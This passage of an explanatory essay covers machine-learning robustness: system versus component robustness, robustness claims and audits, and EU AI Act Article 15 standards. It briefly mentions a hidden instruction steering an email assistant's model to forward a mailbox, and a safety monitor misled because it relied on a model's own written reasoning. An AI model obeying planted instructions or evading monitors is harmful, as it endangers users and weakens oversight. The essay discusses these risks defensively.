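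Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The brakes may fail after the recogniser labels a stop sign correctly, much as Cloudflare's network went down without any reported fault in the model that scored requests. The argument also needs the premise that the other parts work or fail harmlessly. The conclusion should also be narrower than "the car is robust", because the premises cover only the stated conditions.

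Schnitzer and colleagues warn that thresholds for a single component can create false confidence in the safety of the whole system. They want experts in safety, AI and the field of use to judge together whether the component evidence is adequate. Owotogbe and colleagues ask auditors to check selected failures across data, model, software, infrastructure and the people involved. Testing the whole car reduces the need to infer its safety from component results, but it is too slow to cover every condition. Component tests can cover many conditions quickly, and the manufacturer can use whole-car tests to check how inputs reach the model and what happens when the model makes an error.

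### When a system can tolerate a fragile model

A system can be robust even if its model fails a test. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the car stopped at signs that its detector had missed in many frames. Similarly, an email assistant with narrow permissions can't forward a mailbox even if a hidden instruction gets its model to issue the command.

A car with a much worse sign recogniser can still fail less often than another car if the rest of its system catches more of the recogniser's errors. For example, if one car's recogniser errs on 20% of signs in fog and the rest of the car catches 99% of those errors, 2 signs in 1,000 lead to a failure. If another car's recogniser errs on only 2% of signs in fog but the rest of that car catches just 80% of the errors, 4 signs in 1,000 lead to a failure, which is twice as many.

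Safeguards can compensate for a fragile model only if they act before the harm occurs and are not misled by the same things as the model. The Anthropic monitor that relied on a model's own written reasoning did not meet the second condition. Safeguards also need enough capacity to handle the model's errors. A recogniser that misreads 20% of signs gives them ten times as many errors as one that misreads 2%, and human helpers may fall behind, as Waymo's did during the power cut.

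The system must also still complete its task. A car that stops whenever its recogniser has low confidence will rarely run a stop sign, but in fog it may never reach its destination. Whether this car is robust to fog depends on whether the target is the number of signs it runs or the number of journeys it completes.

If a single network turns camera images into steering commands and nothing checks those commands, a fragile model will usually make the whole car fragile. In other designs, a failed model test does not show whether the car is fragile, and the developers have to show that the safeguards stop the particular failure the test found.

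### Is a system only as robust as its weakest link?

A system is exactly as robust as its weakest part when every part has to work and each has a fixed limit. Suppose a car's camera gives usable images in fog down to a visibility of 50 metres, its recogniser reads signs down to 100 metres, and its planning software can stop the car in time down to 70 metres. The car copes with fog only down to 100 metres, the recogniser's limit, so a better camera would not help.

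With random failures, a chain is usually weaker than its weakest link. If the car needs five parts and each works 99% of the time, independently of the others, all five work together only

0.99⁵ ≈ 95.1%

of the time. A manufacturer whose parts each pass a 99% test therefore can't claim 99% for the car.

A system with redundant parts can be more robust than any one of its parts. If a car's two pedestrian detectors together miss 1% of pedestrians, adding a weaker, independent detector that misses half of all pedestrians lowers this to 0.5%.

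The saying fits deliberate attacks well, because attackers can look for the easiest way in. If a company guards four entry points and neglects a fifth, its average level of protection hardly matters. But the part that is easiest to attack may not be able to do much harm. In the email assistant, for example, the model that reads untrusted text is easy to deceive but has no tools.

NIST applies a similar idea to trustworthiness, saying that the weakest characteristic limits the whole. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle et al., 2025) is more flexible. It rates a system on five dimensions, one of which combines robustness with bias, and gives each dimension a level from 1 to 4. The system must meet every criterion for a level to reach it, so the weakest result within a dimension determines its level. How much each dimension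 matters depends on the user's task, since an analyst working on nuclear non-proliferation has different needs from a curious student. This seems more accurate than a rule that the weakest characteristic always limits the whole, because robustness can't make up for missing privacy when a task requires privacy, but some tasks don't require it.

### How to write a robustness claim

Owotogbe and colleagues define a robustness claim as an assertion that a named object will maintain a stated behaviour under specified conditions, judged by a stated acceptance criterion. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the behaviour is the target, the conditions give the modifier and its domain, and the criterion sets the tolerance. The claim must also name its object, so that readers know whether it is about a training procedure, a model or a whole car. The table gives an invented example for each layer.

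| | Data robustness | Algorithmic robustness | System robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The procedure that trains the sign recogniser | Version 3.2 of the trained recogniser | The car with version 3.2 installed, without help from the driver |
| Behaviour | Accuracy of the resulting model on a checked test set | Accuracy on a fixed set of sign images | Stopping before the line at stop signs |
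| Conditions | Wrong labels on up to 2% of the training photographs, in the patterns that annotators really produce | The same images with added fog, down to a visibility of 100 metres | Fog down to a visibility of 100 metres, on wet and dry roads, at up to 50 km/h |
| Acceptance criterion | A drop of at most 1 percentage point in each of ten retrainings | A drop of at most 10 percentage points at every density tested | Fewer than 1 missed stop in 1,000 approaches, with 95% confidence |

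Testing these claims requires different kinds of access. An auditor who can only send images to the recogniser and see its outputs can test the algorithmic claim. Testing the data claim requires the training data and training code. Testing the system claim requires the car or a good simulation of it, and about 3,000 representative approaches without a missed stop.

None of the three claims implies another. Zaro's intrusion detectors, for example, caught nearly all altered versions of known attacks but missed many flows from attack families left out of training.

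Owotogbe and colleagues also want an audit's scope to include its assumptions and justify its exclusions. If the claim about the car does not cover snow, the manufacturer should say so, because a buyer may not notice that snow is missing from a list of conditions.

### How a claim expires

A claim about version 3.2 of the recogniser does not cover version 3.3, even if the only change is lower-precision arithmetic on a new chip. Retraining on new data also produces a new model, which needs its own tests.

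A change in the surroundings, by contrast, can undermine a conclusion about the car without changing the model's test results. If the country introduces a new road sign, the recogniser's accuracy on the old images stays the same, but those images no longer represent the road. The argument from the model to the car assumes that they do, so it now has a false premise.

Evidence can also stop supporting a claim even if the car and the road stay the same. For example, a stronger attack published a year later may show that a claim about accuracy under attack was false from the start.

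Owotogbe and colleagues therefore want auditors to reassess robustness when the data, users, attacks, model or deployment conditions change. A manufacturer could write these triggers into its robustness claim, for example by stating that the claim lapses when a new road sign appears or the car goes on sale in another country.

Testing tools go out of date too. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) examined 28 such tools on GitHub. On 21 January 2026, five were active, 22 had received no changes to their main code for 180 days, and one had been made read-only by its owner. The estimated median time before a tool became inactive was about 3.4 years. Even popular tools became inactive, including CleverHans, a library with over 6,400 stars on GitHub. An inactive tool may still work, but it may lack newer attacks,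 so a model that passes its tests could be less robust than it seems. The researchers recommend recording the version and maintenance state of any tool that provides evidence.

### What agreement among practitioners shows

In a study published in October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues screened 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and derived 43 requirements for audits from them. In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated every requirement on a five-point scale. They agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of the ratings, and for each of 41 requirements, at least three quarters of them agreed.

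These figures measure opinion, not whether audits work. Respondents could agree that an audit should check data quality without giving anything up, but in a real audit, auditors must divide limited time and money among the checks. The sample may also have been unusually favourable to audits. The researchers invited 1,720 people, most of whom they had found by searching GitHub for work on robustness, and only 8.3% responded. People who fill in a long questionnaire about robustness audits probably think such audits are worthwhile.

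Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits. One way to test them would be to give two groups of auditors the same systems with planted faults, let only one group use the requirements, and compare how many faults each group finds.

The requirement that nobody rated is perhaps the most informative. After two respondents pointed out that the list neglected outside suppliers, the researchers went back to the 74 papers, found support in six, and added a requirement to cover them. Auditors must identify the external models, data, software and services on which a system depends, assess what would happen if one failed or changed, and state how limited access restricts their conclusion. For example, if a car manufacturer bought its recogniser and can't see the training data, an auditor could report that the algorithmic claim has support but the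 data claim remains untested.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems, such as some used in employment, education and law enforcement, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Providers that breach their obligations may face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act leaves cars mainly to separate vehicle laws, so Article 15 would not apply directly to the road-sign recogniser.

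The article touches on all three layers, but it separates attacks from other disturbances:

- Data: systems that keep learning after release must limit the risk that their own biased outputs influence their later inputs. The Act also requires measures against poisoning, which it treats as a matter of cybersecurity. Ordinary labelling errors come mainly under a different article, on data governance.
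- Algorithmic: the Act requires measures against adversarial examples, again as a matter of cybersecurity.
- System: the whole must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the Act suggests backups and fail-safe plans.

A provider that assigns "robustness" to one team and "cybersecurity" to another would therefore split responsibility for the data layer between them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes a more general gap between legal terminology and machine learning research.

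Providers do not have to comply with Article 15 yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law of 8 July 2026 postponed it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products regulated by other EU laws. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

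Under the EU's AI Act, a system is presumed to comply with a requirement if it conforms to the corresponding harmonised standard, a European standard whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. By October 2026, only one such standard existed for the Act, and it concerns quality management. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) set up a drafting group and allowed standards to skip the formal vote after a successful public consultation. When a standard skips the vote, comments from the consultation can be addressed only in its next version.

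Work on a separate robustness standard has only just begun. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date. In the meantime, the *Robustness guideline* from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, offers non-binding advice, but it still refers to an earlier plan for a joint standard on accuracy and robustness.

The standard on attacks is further along. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes a draft cybersecurity standard that covers poisoning and adversarial examples. The draft went to public consultation in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282* lists January 2027 as the publication date. Providers may therefore get a standard on sabotaged training data well before one on robustness to ordinary errors.

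### Is the duty too vague?

Tamponi and colleagues call Article 15 vague because it sets general objectives without metrics or thresholds. An assessor can't check a test result against a requirement to be "as resilient as possible". A careless provider could test its system against mild noise, choose a threshold that the system already meets and claim compliance, and even a careful provider can't tell when it has done enough to avoid a fine.

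However, a single test or threshold in the law would probably be worse. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies that used the same general kind of neural network to look for disease in medical images. One network detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it against adversarial attacks. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones to see whether it would work for a different population. A law that required only one of these tests would miss the risk that the other study examined.

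The right measure of performance depends on what the system is used for. A filter that selects videos for children should let through as few harmful ones as possible, even if it rejects many harmless ones. A shop may accept false alarms if its system catches most shoplifters.

Tamponi and colleagues would therefore keep the law and the general standards broad, and add detailed standards for particular fields. A shared repository would hold recommended tests, and providers could propose new ones. This would fit the Commission's request that the standards bodies give providers at least a range of technical options to choose from. But providers have an interest in proposing tests that their own products pass, so someone independent would have to vet the proposals.

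Moving the details from the law into standards also makes them harder to scrutinise. Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright restricts access to standards. In November 2026, the Ombudswoman asked the Commission to be more open about how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Legislators could also require providers to state, before testing, what they are testing, what behaviour they expect, under which conditions, and what result would be acceptable. Providers would also have to justify every exclusion. The law would not fix the content of these claims, so railway companies could concentrate on fog and hospitals on differences between patients, but neither could choose a threshold after seeing the results. Each field would still need detailed standards to settle how strict the threshold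 should be.
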